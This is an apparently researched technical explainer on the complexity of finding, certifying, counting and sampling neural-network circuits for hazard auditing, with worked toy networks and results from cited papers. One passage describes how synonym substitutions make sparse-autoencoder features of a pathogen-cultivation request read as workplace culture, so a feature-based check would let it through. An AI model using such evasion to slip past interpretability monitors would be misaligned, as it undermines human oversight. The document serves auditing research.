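An auditor can make an audit feasible by keeping some quantity small or by asking a weaker question. An auditor who does not insist on the smallest circuit can get several weaker answers in polynomial time, and can use a verifier to find circuits that provably match a small network over a whole region of inputs. Weaker answers support fewer conclusions about the hazard.

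### A circuit with one known breaking point

A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron, the breaking point, whose removal makes the circuit fail. Its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues find such a circuit by binary search:

1. Put all the removable neurons in a row, in any order.
2. Record "delete none" as a pass, since the full network matches itself, and "delete all" as a failure.
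3. Delete the neurons from the start of the row up to a point halfway between the current pass and the current failure, and run what is left.
4. If the output is right, this point becomes the current pass. Otherwise it becomes the current failure.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the pass and the failure are one neuron apart. The passing circuit is the answer, and that one neuron is its breaking point.

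The row starts with a pass and ends with a failure, so somewhere a pass comes directly before a failure. Each test halves the stretch left to search, so a network of n neurons needs about log₂ n tests, or about 20 for a million neurons.

The four-vertex clique network has eight removable neurons. Suppose the row is edge 3-4, vertex 4, edge 1-2, edge 1-3, edge 2-3, and then vertices 1, 2 and 3. Deleting the first four leaves one active edge neuron, so the output is wrong. Deleting only the first two leaves the triangle, which passes. Deleting the first three leaves two active edge neurons, which fails. These three tests give the auditor the triangle's circuit and identify edge neuron 1-2 as the breaking point.

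This was a lucky order. If vertex neuron 3 comes first in the row, all three tests fail and the search returns the whole network, with vertex neuron 3 as the breaking point. The answer is correct, but it includes edge neuron 3-4 and vertex neuron 4, which aren't necessary for the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients or other heuristics to put the least important neurons first.

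The search also works only if the circuit fails when every removable neuron is gone, which is not always the case. In the network where an output of 0 meant refusing a dangerous request, the output neuron gives 0 even with no hidden neurons. To study the refusal, an auditor would first have to find a set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and then search between the circuit left after that removal and the full network.

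Deleting a breaking point breaks the circuit when the circuit runs alone, but it may not break the network. In the toy network that deletes its logs, either hidden neuron is enough to cause the deletion on the request (1, 1, 1). With A first in the row, the search returns the circuit containing only B, with B as its breaking point. If the auditor deletes B from the deployed system, the network still deletes the logs through A. The auditor has learned one place to intervene and can test that intervention with a single run, but has no evidence of having found every hazardous part.

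The method covers only the inputs the auditor supplies. If the circuit must match the network on every input, each test requires solving a co-NP-complete verification problem. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether some other method runs in polynomial time.

### Patching, and neurons that respond to one concept

The same search works for patching if the auditor drops the limit on the number of patched neurons. Here the search starts with nothing patched, which fails, and ends with everything patched, which passes. It finds a set of neurons that changes the output as required when patched, and it identifies one neuron in that set for which leaving it out of the patch causes a failure on at least one of the given inputs.

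In the patching network built from the four-vertex graph, patching the hidden neuron for vertex 3 is enough. If the auditor adds the four input-copying neurons to the patch in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, patching the first two fails and patching the first three succeeds. The search returns neurons 1, 2 and 3, with 3 as the breaking point, although the auditor doesn't need 1 and 2. Unlike a breaking point for a sufficient circuit, this one applies to the full network, because the rest of the network keeps running during the test.

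Another polynomial-time question concerns neurons that respond to a single concept, which neuroscientists call gnostic or grandmother neurons. The auditor supplies a set of inputs that contain the concept, a set that don't, and an activation threshold, then looks for at least k neurons that reach the threshold on every input in the first set and on none in the second. To do this, the auditor runs the network once on each input, records the activations and checks each neuron. Each neuron qualifies or fails by itself, so there are no combinations to search.

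In the toy network, suppose the first set contains requests with both the code word and the date, and the second contains requests that lack at least one of them. With a threshold of ½, neuron A qualifies. If no neuron in a network qualifies, the recorded activations are enough to prove it, so a "none exists" answer is as easy to check as a "one exists" answer. However, a group of neurons may together represent the concept even if no single neuron qualifies. A neuron that qualifies may also have no effect on the network's behaviour. The auditor can additionally require that silencing the neuron changes the behaviour, and the question stays tractable.

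### Four degrees of minimality

Between a quasi-minimal circuit and the smallest one there is room for other guarantees. Hadad and colleagues define four degrees of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six components. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines its components with exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
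- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Equal components cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is sufficient here if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are sufficient. The table shows how many of them meet each definition, and how many sufficiency tests it takes to find one in a network of n components.

| Degree | What breaks the circuit | Example | Circuits that qualify | Tests needed |
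|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component | All six | 16 | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 | Up to about n²/2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | v₂, v₄ | 5 | Polynomial number not known in general |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller sufficient circuit exists | v₁ | 1 | NP-hard to find |

"Subset-minimal" and "cardinally minimal" are other names for minimal and minimum, respectively. The circuit v₁ to v₅ is locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components changes the output, although Hadad and colleagues use it as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit that fails the stricter definitions. The full network is a better example, because removing v₁ changes the output and removing v₆ does not.

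Local minimality can mislead an auditor into thinking that every component of a circuit is needed. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, v₁ works alone and v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, but removing any single component changes the output. A subset-minimal circuit has no components that can be removed, singly or together, though it may still be larger than necessary, as the circuit of v₂ and v₄ is. The complexity of finding a subset-minimal circuit for a given input, with no limit on the circuit's size, is an open problem.

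Even the smallest circuit does not include every component that can produce the behaviour. In this example, the minimum circuit is v₁ alone, but if the auditor deletes v₁, v₃ and v₅, the remaining components still output x₂.

### Why deleting components one at a time can stall

Greedy deletion, which removes components one at a time, takes one test per component. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a leading circuit-finding method of this kind gives useful results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this also explains why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs.

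A single pass does not even guarantee local minimality. Suppose three neurons, P, Q and S, each output 1, and the network's output is step(P + Q − S − 1). The sum is 0, so the output is 1. Deleting P or Q lowers the sum to −1 and changes the output, so a pass in the order P, Q, S keeps both. It then deletes S, the suppressor. Either P or Q alone would now be enough, but the pass has already checked both. The final circuit, made up of P and Q, has no breaking point, although both neurons were breaking points in the full network.

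Hadad and colleagues therefore also consider an exhaustive version that repeats the pass until nothing more can go. In this example the second pass deletes P and leaves Q alone, which is the minimum. In general the exhaustive version guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but no more than that. Their counterexample is a network that computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x) + x

for inputs between 0 and 1, with one hidden component for each term. Deleting either relu term, or the final x, changes the output, so greedy deletion stops at once, however often it repeats. Deleting both relu terms together would leave x, which is enough alone.

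The excess can be arbitrarily large. With 500 such cancelling pairs, the network has 1,001 hidden components, and greedy deletion keeps them all even though one would be enough. An auditor who ablated each component in turn would see the output change every time, and might conclude that the behaviour was spread across the whole network.

### When adding parts never breaks a circuit

Greedy deletion stalls in these examples because adding a component to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. For example, Q is sufficient alone but not with S. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if every circuit containing a sufficient circuit is also sufficient.

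If the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller sufficient circuit, and let c be a component in the final circuit but not in the smaller one. When the pass tested c, everything in the smaller circuit was still present, so removing c would have left a circuit that contained the smaller one. By monotonicity, that circuit would have been sufficient, so the pass would have deleted c, and c could not be in the final circuit.

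One simple case is a network that outputs 1 on a given input and has no negative weights. Adding neurons to a circuit can only raise the sums, so an output of 1 stays 1. The clique network is an example, yet finding its minimum circuit is still NP-hard. Monotonicity therefore makes a minimal circuit easy to find, but not a minimum one.

For networks with negative weights, Hadad and colleagues propose a stricter test. The circuit's output must stay close to the full network's for every input in a region, even when the components outside the circuit take their values from any other input in that region or a larger one. A component added to the circuit gets its computed value instead of one taken from another input. If the test already allowed that computed value, the enlarged circuit is tested only on cases that the original circuit passed, so the test is monotonic.

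This argument also requires that activations taken from different inputs can always occur together on a single input in the larger region. But the first layer's activations determine the second's. If an auditor takes the first layer's activations from one image and the second layer's from another, the two can occur together only if both images give the same second-layer activations. The condition therefore fails in any network whose second-layer activations vary at all across the region. For such networks, the theorem doesn't guarantee that greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal circuit, although the test may still be monotonic.

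An auditor could restore the guarantee with an even stricter test, in which the neurons outside the circuit may take any combination of values from intervals calculated layer by layer. Each neuron's interval contains every value it can take when the neurons before it vary independently within their own intervals. A neuron added to the circuit therefore always takes a value that the test already allowed. However, the circuits would probably be larger, because many of the allowed combinations never occur in the network.

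### A lower bound on the smallest circuit

The hitting-set method also depends on monotonicity, which ensures that every sufficient circuit contains a member of every blocking set. If a sufficient circuit contained no member of some blocking set, removing that set would leave the circuit intact, and by monotonicity the rest of the network would be sufficient too. This is a contradiction, because removing a blocking set breaks the behaviour.

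The smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is itself sufficient. If it were not, the components outside it would form a blocking set, but a hitting set must contain at least one component from every blocking set.

Without monotonicity, the lower bound can be wrong. In the network with P, Q and S, removing either P or Q breaks the behaviour. The method therefore treats both as part of every sufficient circuit and gives a lower bound of two, but Q alone is sufficient. In the network with 500 cancelling pairs, the method would give a lower bound of 1,001, although the true minimum is one.

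The relation also holds in reverse, and the reverse matters more to an auditor who wants to disable a hazard. The smallest blocking set is the smallest set that contains a member of every sufficient circuit. On the request (1, 1, 1), A alone and B alone are each sufficient in the toy network, so the auditor has to delete both. An auditor who knows only one circuit, even the smallest, knows only one of the requirements that a successful deletion has to meet.

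Hadad and colleagues tested single components, then pairs, then triples, skipping any set that contained a blocking set already found. After each size, they computed the hitting set and checked whether it was sufficient. If it was, the search could stop. A network with 34 components has 6,579 sets of up to three. The tests are independent, so the researchers ran 14 at a time, with a limit of 30 seconds each. One image would still take almost four hours if every test ran to the limit.

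They compared this with greedy deletion and binary search on 50 images of handwritten digits. Binary search finished first but gave the largest circuits, while greedy deletion took longer and gave smaller ones. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound from the hitting sets, as expected if the test was monotonic, but this doesn't prove that it was. A circuit that matched the bound is therefore proven to be the smallest possible only if the test was monotonic.

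### What certification adds, and what it costs

Minimality concerns which parts a circuit contains. A separate question is how many inputs the circuit has been shown to handle. Hadad and colleagues tested this on four standard verification benchmarks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet).

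For each benchmark they took at least 100 batches of three images and searched for one circuit per batch by greedily deleting components, which meant setting them to zero. They ran two versions of this search. The ordinary search accepted a deletion if the circuit's output stayed close to the network's on the three images. The certified search accepted it only if a verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved that the outputs stayed close for every small change to the pixels. For the certified search, they joined the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and used the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. For the three classifiers, they measured closeness by the score of the correct class.

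| Benchmark | Components | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Time, ordinary | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

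A filter is a group of neurons that looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image. (The paper gives 31 neurons for the MNIST network in some places, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits were robust by construction, and they needed only about one to three extra components on average. On MNIST, a certified circuit contained about four neurons that the ordinary circuit for the same images lacked. An auditor who relied on the ordinary search would have missed those neurons, even though the ordinary circuit reproduced the network's output on all three images.

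The similar sizes depend on how much the pixels may change. In the main MNIST experiment, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits were robust, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. A circuit containing 85% of the network explains little about how it works. The sizes also depend on the criterion for matching the network's output. When the circuit only had to preserve the winning class by a margin, 73% of the ordinary MNIST circuits were robust, but the certified ones were more than twice as large, at 12.0 neurons against 5.2.

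Certification took about 2,000 times as long as the ordinary search on MNIST and 13,000 times as long on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST network has only 10,479 parameters. Verifiers cannot yet handle networks the size of a frontier model. A time limit also weakens minimality. If the verifier can't determine in time whether deleting a component would preserve the guarantee, the search has to keep that component, so a certified circuit may contain unnecessary components.

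The guarantee covers only small changes to three chosen images, so it would not reveal a trigger that looks different from all three. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that methods like this certify how a circuit behaves but do not supply a unique correct circuit.

Certificates for patching should be read differently, because the components outside the circuit take values from images close to the original, and those values still carry most of the information about it. In one run of the experiment with 50 digits, the search returned an empty circuit, because the output stayed within tolerance even when every component took its value from a nearby image. Hadad and colleagues excluded that case, but the same effect appears in the size of the circuits certified for patching on MNIST, which averaged 11.3 neurons with a pixel limit of 0.005 and 23.2 with a limit of 0.05. If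 a neuron is missing from such a circuit, small changes in its activation don't matter much to the output, but the neuron may still be essential to the behaviour.

### Certificates for larger models

Other researchers have certified different properties so that they can work with larger models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that the circuit an auditor finds often changes when a few example inputs change. Its method runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on 1,000 random samples of the examples and counts how often each component appears in the resulting circuits. In the main image experiments, each sample omits each example with probability 60%, and the final circuit includes only components that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits.

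Changing one example affects only the 40% of samples that include it. A component with 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority. For a general omission probability p and threshold τ, the component keeps its majority after up to r changes if pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. Protection against many changes requires very small samples. The largest number of changes for which Anani and colleagues report protection is 59, which requires omitting more than 98% of the examples from each sample.

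The circuit itself can change, contrary to the theorem's stronger claim that it stays the same. Suppose the underlying method always includes a neuron unless one particular image is in the sample. Adding that image to the examples lowers the neuron's share from 100% to 60%. The neuron still has a majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so it drops out of the circuit.

The method needs no verifier and takes only about 2.4 times as long as the underlying search. Anani and colleagues applied it to large image classifiers and to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where the circuits for one task had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary ones with no loss of accuracy. But a stable circuit may not be faithful to the network, and an auditor needs to know what the network does, including its mistakes. On a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full network was right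 7% of the time and its certified circuits 94% of the time, so the circuits disagreed with the network on most of those images. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so one that favoured that class regardless of the image would score well.

Auditors of language models often work with a stand-in for part of the model. One kind is a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of active features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the main features of a request describe cultivating a pathogen. Replacing words in the request with synonyms makes the main features describe workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on those features would let the request through.

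Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far such stand-ins can differ from the model when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They did this one layer at a time because the verifier could not handle the whole model. Retraining an autoencoder for GPT-2 with verification in mind reduced the certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20. This may be partly due to the model itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of sentences in which a synonym replaced a single word. A tight error bound makes the stand-in more trustworthy, but an auditor still can't rely on its most active features to detect hazards.

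Researchers can also change a model until a solver can check it. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this with a model the size of GPT-2 on the task of choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The changes included removing the steps that rescale activations between layers and replacing attention heads, which move information between words, with short explicit programs. A solver proved in 67 seconds that the resulting three-edge circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each edge is necessary for at least some of them.

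The proof applies to the altered model, so it helps an auditor only if the developer deploys that model. The approach also doesn't work equally well for similar tasks. For choosing between two kinds of closing bracket, the only exact circuit Somani found needed all 144 attention heads. Proving that every edge in a circuit is necessary also doesn't rule out other mechanisms elsewhere in the model that can produce the same behaviour, and Somani doesn't claim there are none.

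## Counting the circuits that produce a behaviour

A search that returns one circuit does not show how many others produce the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that counting the circuits before a search would show whether a heuristic is likely to find a suitable one. After a search, a count would show whether the circuit found is one of three or one of a million, which affects how much an auditor can conclude from it.

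Exact counts are very hard to obtain. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) recounts Toda's proof that a polynomial-time algorithm with instant answers to #P questions could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. These problems include finding a small circuit that matches a network on every input. Estimating a count is easier than computing it exactly, but still difficult.

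### Reductions that preserve the count

An ordinary reduction preserves only the yes-or-no answer. One solution of the original problem may turn into many solutions of the new one, so counting the new ones may not reveal the original number. A parsimonious reduction is a polynomial-time conversion that keeps the number of solutions the same, so if the original solutions are hard to count, the new ones are too.

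The conversion from cliques to circuits is parsimonious, meaning that it preserves the number of solutions. Cliques of k vertices correspond one-to-one with sufficient circuits of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons, and no sufficient circuit is smaller. The four-vertex graph has one triangle, so its network has one sufficient circuit of eight neurons. Adding the edges 1-4 and 2-4 makes any three vertices form a triangle, so the network then has four such circuits. Counting cliques of a given size is #P-complete, so counting sufficient circuits of at most a given size is #P-complete too.

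The same conversion works for circuits that must match the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues call these global counts #P-complete in their main text, but they prove only that the counts are #P-hard. To be #P-complete, a problem must also be in #P, which requires a quick way to check each solution, and no quick way is known to check that a circuit matches a network on every input.

Small circuits in shallow networks are no easier to count. As with finding a circuit, the clique network shows that counting is #W[1]-hard even if depth, weights, circuit size and the numbers of inputs and outputs are all parameters at once. (#W[1] is the counting counterpart of W[1].)

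### Counting minimal circuits

An auditor might want to count only minimal circuits, since adding superfluous neurons to one circuit can produce many others. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting minimal circuits is #P-hard by reducing from the problem of counting minimal vertex covers. A minimal vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph, but would miss at least one edge if any vertex were removed.

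They reuse the vertex cover network from their approximation proof, which has five layers:

- One input neuron, which outputs 1.
- A NOT neuron for each vertex, which therefore outputs 0.
- An AND neuron for each edge, fed by the neurons for its two ends, which also outputs 0.
- A NOT neuron for each edge, which outputs 1.
- One output neuron, which gives 1 only if all the edge NOT neurons are active.

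A sufficient circuit must include every edge NOT neuron. Because circuits must connect the input to the output, it must also include every AND neuron and at least one vertex neuron for each edge. The auditor can choose only which vertex neurons to keep, and the circuit is sufficient exactly when the corresponding vertices form a cover.

For the graph with edges 1-2, 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4, the network has 14 neurons. Seven of the 16 sets of vertex neurons are covers, so there are seven sufficient circuits. Three are minimal: those that keep vertices 1 and 3, vertices 2 and 3, or vertices 1, 2 and 4. Each minimal cover gives exactly one minimal circuit, and counting minimal covers is #P-complete.

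Like the approximation proof, this one depends on the rule that circuits must connect from input to output. Without that rule, the network would have only one minimal circuit. A network with one hidden neuron per vertex and one output neuron per edge avoids this problem. Each output neuron outputs 1 if at least one of its two vertex neurons is present, so the sufficient circuits are exactly the vertex covers, with or without the rule.

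You can easily find one minimal cover by starting with all the vertices and deleting, one at a time, any that aren't needed to cover the edges. But a graph can have a huge number of minimal covers. If it consists of 20 separate edges, a minimal cover contains one end of each, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal covers. The corresponding network has 82 neurons, and each of its million minimal circuits has 62, so all of them are also minimum. The count is a simple multiplication here because the edges share no vertices. When edges do share vertices, each choice restricts others, and no general shortcut for counting the covers is known.

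Adolfi and colleagues also state that counting minimal circuits is in #P, but their proof has a gap. It describes an algorithm that guesses a circuit and then verifies that it is minimal, but doesn't explain how to verify minimality in polynomial time. Testing single deletions is not enough, because it establishes only local minimality.

For networks with two output neurons, checking minimality is co-NP-complete. Suppose four hidden neurons contribute 3, 5, −8 and 6 to a total. One output neuron gives 1 if the total is at least 6, and the other gives 1 if it is at most 6. The full network's total is 6, so both outputs are 1. Deleting neurons preserves both outputs only if their contributions add up to zero, as 3, 5 and −8 do. An auditor checking whether such a network is a minimal circuit must therefore determine whether any numbers in a list add up to zero, which is an NP-complete problem.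 Counting minimal circuits may therefore be even harder than the problems in #P. The proof that it is #P-hard still holds, because it doesn't require a quick test for minimality.

### Networks whose circuits can be counted

In a network with one hidden layer and one output neuron, deleting one hidden neuron doesn't affect the others, so on a given input each one adds a fixed amount to the output neuron's sum. Counting sufficient circuits means counting the sets of hidden neurons whose contributions keep the sum on the same side of the threshold. In the toy network that deletes its logs, each of the two hidden neurons contributes 1 on the request (1, 1, 1) and at least one has to stay, so there are three sufficient circuits.

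This is the same problem as counting the inputs that a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, accepts. Barceló and colleagues proved that counting these inputs exactly is #P-complete if the weights can be very large numbers. Counting sufficient circuits is therefore #P-complete even when the circuits don't have to be minimal or within a size limit, a case that Adolfi and colleagues' theorems don't cover.

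If the weights are small whole numbers, however, the count takes polynomial time. The auditor goes through the neurons one by one and records how many subsets produce each possible total. For 40 neurons that each contribute a whole number between −100 and 100, there are 8,001 possible totals, so the count takes about 320,000 additions, while checking every circuit would take about a trillion runs. Barceló and colleagues also show that, for weights of any size, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the true count. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for counting the inputs that a multi-layer perceptron accepts.

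The layer-by-layer method for narrow networks whose neurons take few values can also be adapted to count circuits. For each pattern of activations, the auditor records how many sets of neurons produce it, rather than the size of the smallest set.

### Number and density

The success of a random search for circuits depends on the density of solutions, their share of all candidates, which can be very low even when there are many solutions. Suppose a network has 100 removable neurons and a million circuits of the kind an auditor wants. A random subset of the neurons is one of these circuits with a probability of about 2²⁰/2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰, so finding one at a billion tries per second would take about 38 million years on average. If one subset in 1,000 qualified, the search would take about 1,000 tries on average, however large the network.

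If circuits have no size limit and may contain disconnected neurons, adding an idle neuron (one whose outgoing weights are all zero) to a network doubles the number of sufficient circuits, because each existing circuit can include it or not. It also doubles the number of subsets of neurons, so the fraction of subsets that are sufficient circuits (the density) stays the same.

*Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026) uses the same idea to show that SAT stays NP-hard even when every solvable formula has exponentially many solutions. If a formula with n variables has a solution, adding 99n variables that occur in no clause gives it at least 2⁹⁹ⁿ solutions, but solving the new formula still requires solving the old one. The paper also assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which isn't necessary for this argument.

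### When guided search does better than chance

A guided search can find a solution even when solutions are rare, if its tests on partial choices rule out many candidates at once. In the network built from 20 separate edges, a random choice of vertex neurons has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a minimal circuit. Deleting vertex neurons one at a time produces a minimal circuit every time, after 40 tests, because each test determines whether a neuron can be removed, and later deletions don't change the result.

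Cardinal, Nummenpalo and Welzl (2017), in *Solving and Sampling with Many Solutions*, analysed how search time depends on the density of solutions, ε. Random sampling needs about 1/ε tries. For 3SAT, their randomised algorithm takes about ε^−0.936 steps, times a polynomial. At a density of one in a trillion, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of only about six. Their deterministic algorithm takes about ε^−2.27 steps, which is slower than random sampling, but it can't fail by chance.

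Vertex cover allows a much larger improvement. The search picks a vertex with at least three neighbours and splits into two branches, since any cover contains either that vertex or all its neighbours. Suppose the auditor wants a cover of 100 vertices in a graph of 1,000. After the search has fixed ℓ vertices, there are at most about 1.4656^ℓ branches, and each contains at most a fraction (100/1,000)^ℓ of all sets of 100 vertices. Together the branches contain at most a fraction 0.14656^ℓ of these sets, which is about 10⁻²⁰ at ℓ = 24. If a larger fraction of the sets are covers, the search must already have found one, after about 10,000 branches. Random sampling would take about 10²⁰ tries at that density.

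The advantage shrinks as the cover gets larger, and the guarantee of Cardinal and colleagues is better than random sampling only if the cover contains less than about 47% of the vertices. For circuits in general, there may be no comparable rule for splitting the search, because one neuron can suppress another and the behaviour of a partial circuit may not indicate much about the behaviour of the complete one. A high density is therefore good evidence that search will succeed, but search may also succeed when the density is low.

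### Why plain sampling cannot show that a circuit is absent

An auditor could estimate the density of circuits by testing random subsets of neurons. If none of 3,000 tests finds a circuit, the auditor can be 95% confident that the density is below 0.1%. But in a network of 100 removable neurons, that still allows up to 10²⁷ circuits. All 3,000 tests would almost certainly fail even if there were 2⁵⁰ circuits, so they couldn't distinguish that case from one with no circuits. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) notes that sampling-based counts often scale well but have either no guarantee or a one-sided guarantee that can be arbitrarily loose.

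A useful estimate should be within some percentage of the true number. An algorithm that guarantees this must also distinguish zero from one, because any percentage of zero is zero. A fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme (FPRAS) gets within any chosen percentage of the true number at least three times out of four, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in one divided by the chosen error. Zhang and Su (2024) explain in *Approximately counting maximal independent set is equivalent to #SAT* that the counting version of an NP-complete problem has no FPRAS unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable by a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that may sometimes miss a yes but never reports a false one. Most theorists consider NP = RP about as unlikely as P = NP. So if NP ≠ RP, circuits within a size limit can't be counted even approximately in polynomial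 time.

Allowing a looser estimate doesn't make the counting easier. If a graph has N vertex covers, ten separate copies of it, taken together, have N¹⁰. Estimating N¹⁰ within a factor of two and taking the tenth root therefore gives N to within about 7%.

Minimal circuits need a separate argument because every network has at least one, so the argument can't rely on telling a zero count from a nonzero one. The vertices outside a minimal cover form a maximal independent set, meaning that no two of them are joined by an edge and that adding any other vertex would break this. Zhang and Su reduce counting all independent sets in a graph of n vertices to counting maximal ones. They replace each edge with n + 2 copies of a small structure that can be completed in two ways, or in only one if both ends of the edge are chosen. Each choice of vertices that contains an edge then contributes at most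 1/2ⁿ⁺² as much to the count as an independent set does. There are at most 2ⁿ such choices, so together they add at most a quarter of what one independent set contributes, and the auditor can remove this error by rounding.

The result that Zhang and Su describe as the first of its kind already followed from a stronger theorem. In *Approximately Counting Locally-Optimal Structures* (2014), Goldberg, Gysel and Lapinskas proved that approximating the number of maximal independent sets is as hard as approximating any count in #P, even in bipartite graphs, where the vertices fall into two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. In such graphs a minimum cover can be found in polynomial time, and approximating the number of minimum covers is probably easier than approximating the number of minimal ones. So minimal circuits can be harder to count than minimum ones, even though they are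 generally easier to find.

### Estimating the count with a SAT solver

An auditor with a good SAT solver can do better by estimating the count. Stockmeyer proved that a randomised algorithm can estimate a count to within any fixed percentage, with high probability, if it can query an oracle that answers any NP question in one step. *Approximate Model Counting* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2023) reports that about log n queries are necessary and sufficient for n variables. In practice, a SAT solver takes the place of the oracle.

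The method divides the solutions into small groups of roughly equal size and counts one group:

1. Choose a random half of the neurons, and require the number of them in the circuit to be odd, or to be even, as decided by a coin toss.
2. Add further random constraints of this kind. Each one removes about half of the remaining circuits.
3. When few enough circuits remain, use the solver to list them all.
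4. If there were m constraints, multiply the number listed by 2ᵐ.

Suppose a network has 1,048,576 circuits of the required kind. After 15 constraints, about 32 should remain. If the solver finds 30, the estimate is 30 × 32,768 = 983,040, which is about 6% too low. The group sizes are reliable because any two circuits differ in some neuron, so a random constraint separates them half the time, and the circuits rarely all fall on the same side.

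If no circuit exists, the solver proves it before the auditor adds any constraints, so the method can distinguish a rare circuit from an absent one, which random sampling can't do. The method relies on the solver for the computationally hard step, so it doesn't contradict the hardness results. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the leading program of this kind, ApproxMC, routinely handles problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. A formula encoding the arithmetic of a large language model would be far larger.

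The method also depends on the solver being able to check a candidate circuit quickly. It can do this for circuits that are sufficient for given inputs. For circuits that must match the network on every input, the oracle would have to solve Σ₂ᵖ problems, which a SAT solver can't do directly.

### Counting and sampling

If an auditor can't list every circuit, a fair sample would show what the circuits have in common. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved that almost uniform sampling is as hard as approximate counting for problems in which fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. *Sampling Counting* summarises the result as an equivalence, meaning that an efficient algorithm for either task gives one for the other.

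To turn a counter into a sampler, the auditor estimates how many circuits contain the first neuron and how many don't, then includes that neuron with probability equal to the estimated fraction that contain it. The auditor repeats this for each remaining neuron, counting only circuits that agree with the choices already made.

The auditor can use a sampler to count circuits by measuring how often each neuron appears in the sampled circuits. Six of the seven sufficient circuits in the four-vertex cover network contain vertex neuron 3. Four of those six also contain neuron 1, two of those four contain neuron 2, and one of those two contains neuron 4. Multiplying the fractions gives 6/7 × 4/6 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/7. Only one circuit contains all four neurons, and it makes up 1/7 of the total, so there are seven circuits. At each step the auditor can keep either the circuits with the neuron or those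 without it, whichever are more common, so every fraction is at least about one half and a modest sample measures it accurately. Random subsets of neurons don't have this advantage, because almost all of them may fail to produce the behaviour.

The sample has to be close to uniform, and ordinary circuit searches don't guarantee this. Take a graph made of 20 separate stars, each with a centre joined to 1,000 other vertices. A minimal cover contains either the centre or all the outer vertices of each star, so the cover network again has 2²⁰ minimal circuits. An auditor who deletes vertex neurons in random order will nearly always delete an outer vertex of a star before trying its centre, which then has to stay. About 98% of runs return the same circuit. After 100 runs, the auditor might see only two or three circuits and conclude that there were hardly any others.

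Sampling solutions fairly can be hard even when finding one is easy. Cardinal and colleagues give the example of 2SAT, the version of SAT with two terms per clause. It can be solved in linear time, but no polynomial-time algorithm samples its solutions almost uniformly unless NP = RP. Similarly, the whole vertex cover network is always a sufficient circuit, but sampling fairly from all its sufficient circuits is hard.

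A SAT solver also helps with sampling. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the original sampling algorithm of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, which needs about n² log n solver calls, with the newer UniSamp, which needs about log n. UniSamp benefits from getting a solution from the solver and not just a yes. But Chakraborty and colleagues proved that this extra information makes almost no difference to the number of calls needed for approximate counting.

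### A single solution is no easier to find

Having many solutions can make a search difficult to interpret, but a behaviour with only one small circuit may not be a simpler case. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve SAT even on formulas guaranteed to have at most one solution, unless NP equals RP.

Their proof uses the same kind of random constraints as approximate counting. They add a random number of these constraints to any given formula, hoping to leave exactly one solution. For a solvable formula with 100 variables, this works about once in 800 attempts at worst, so 2,400 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. The special algorithm then finds the remaining solution, which also solves the original formula. Adding constraints can't create a solution if the original formula has none.

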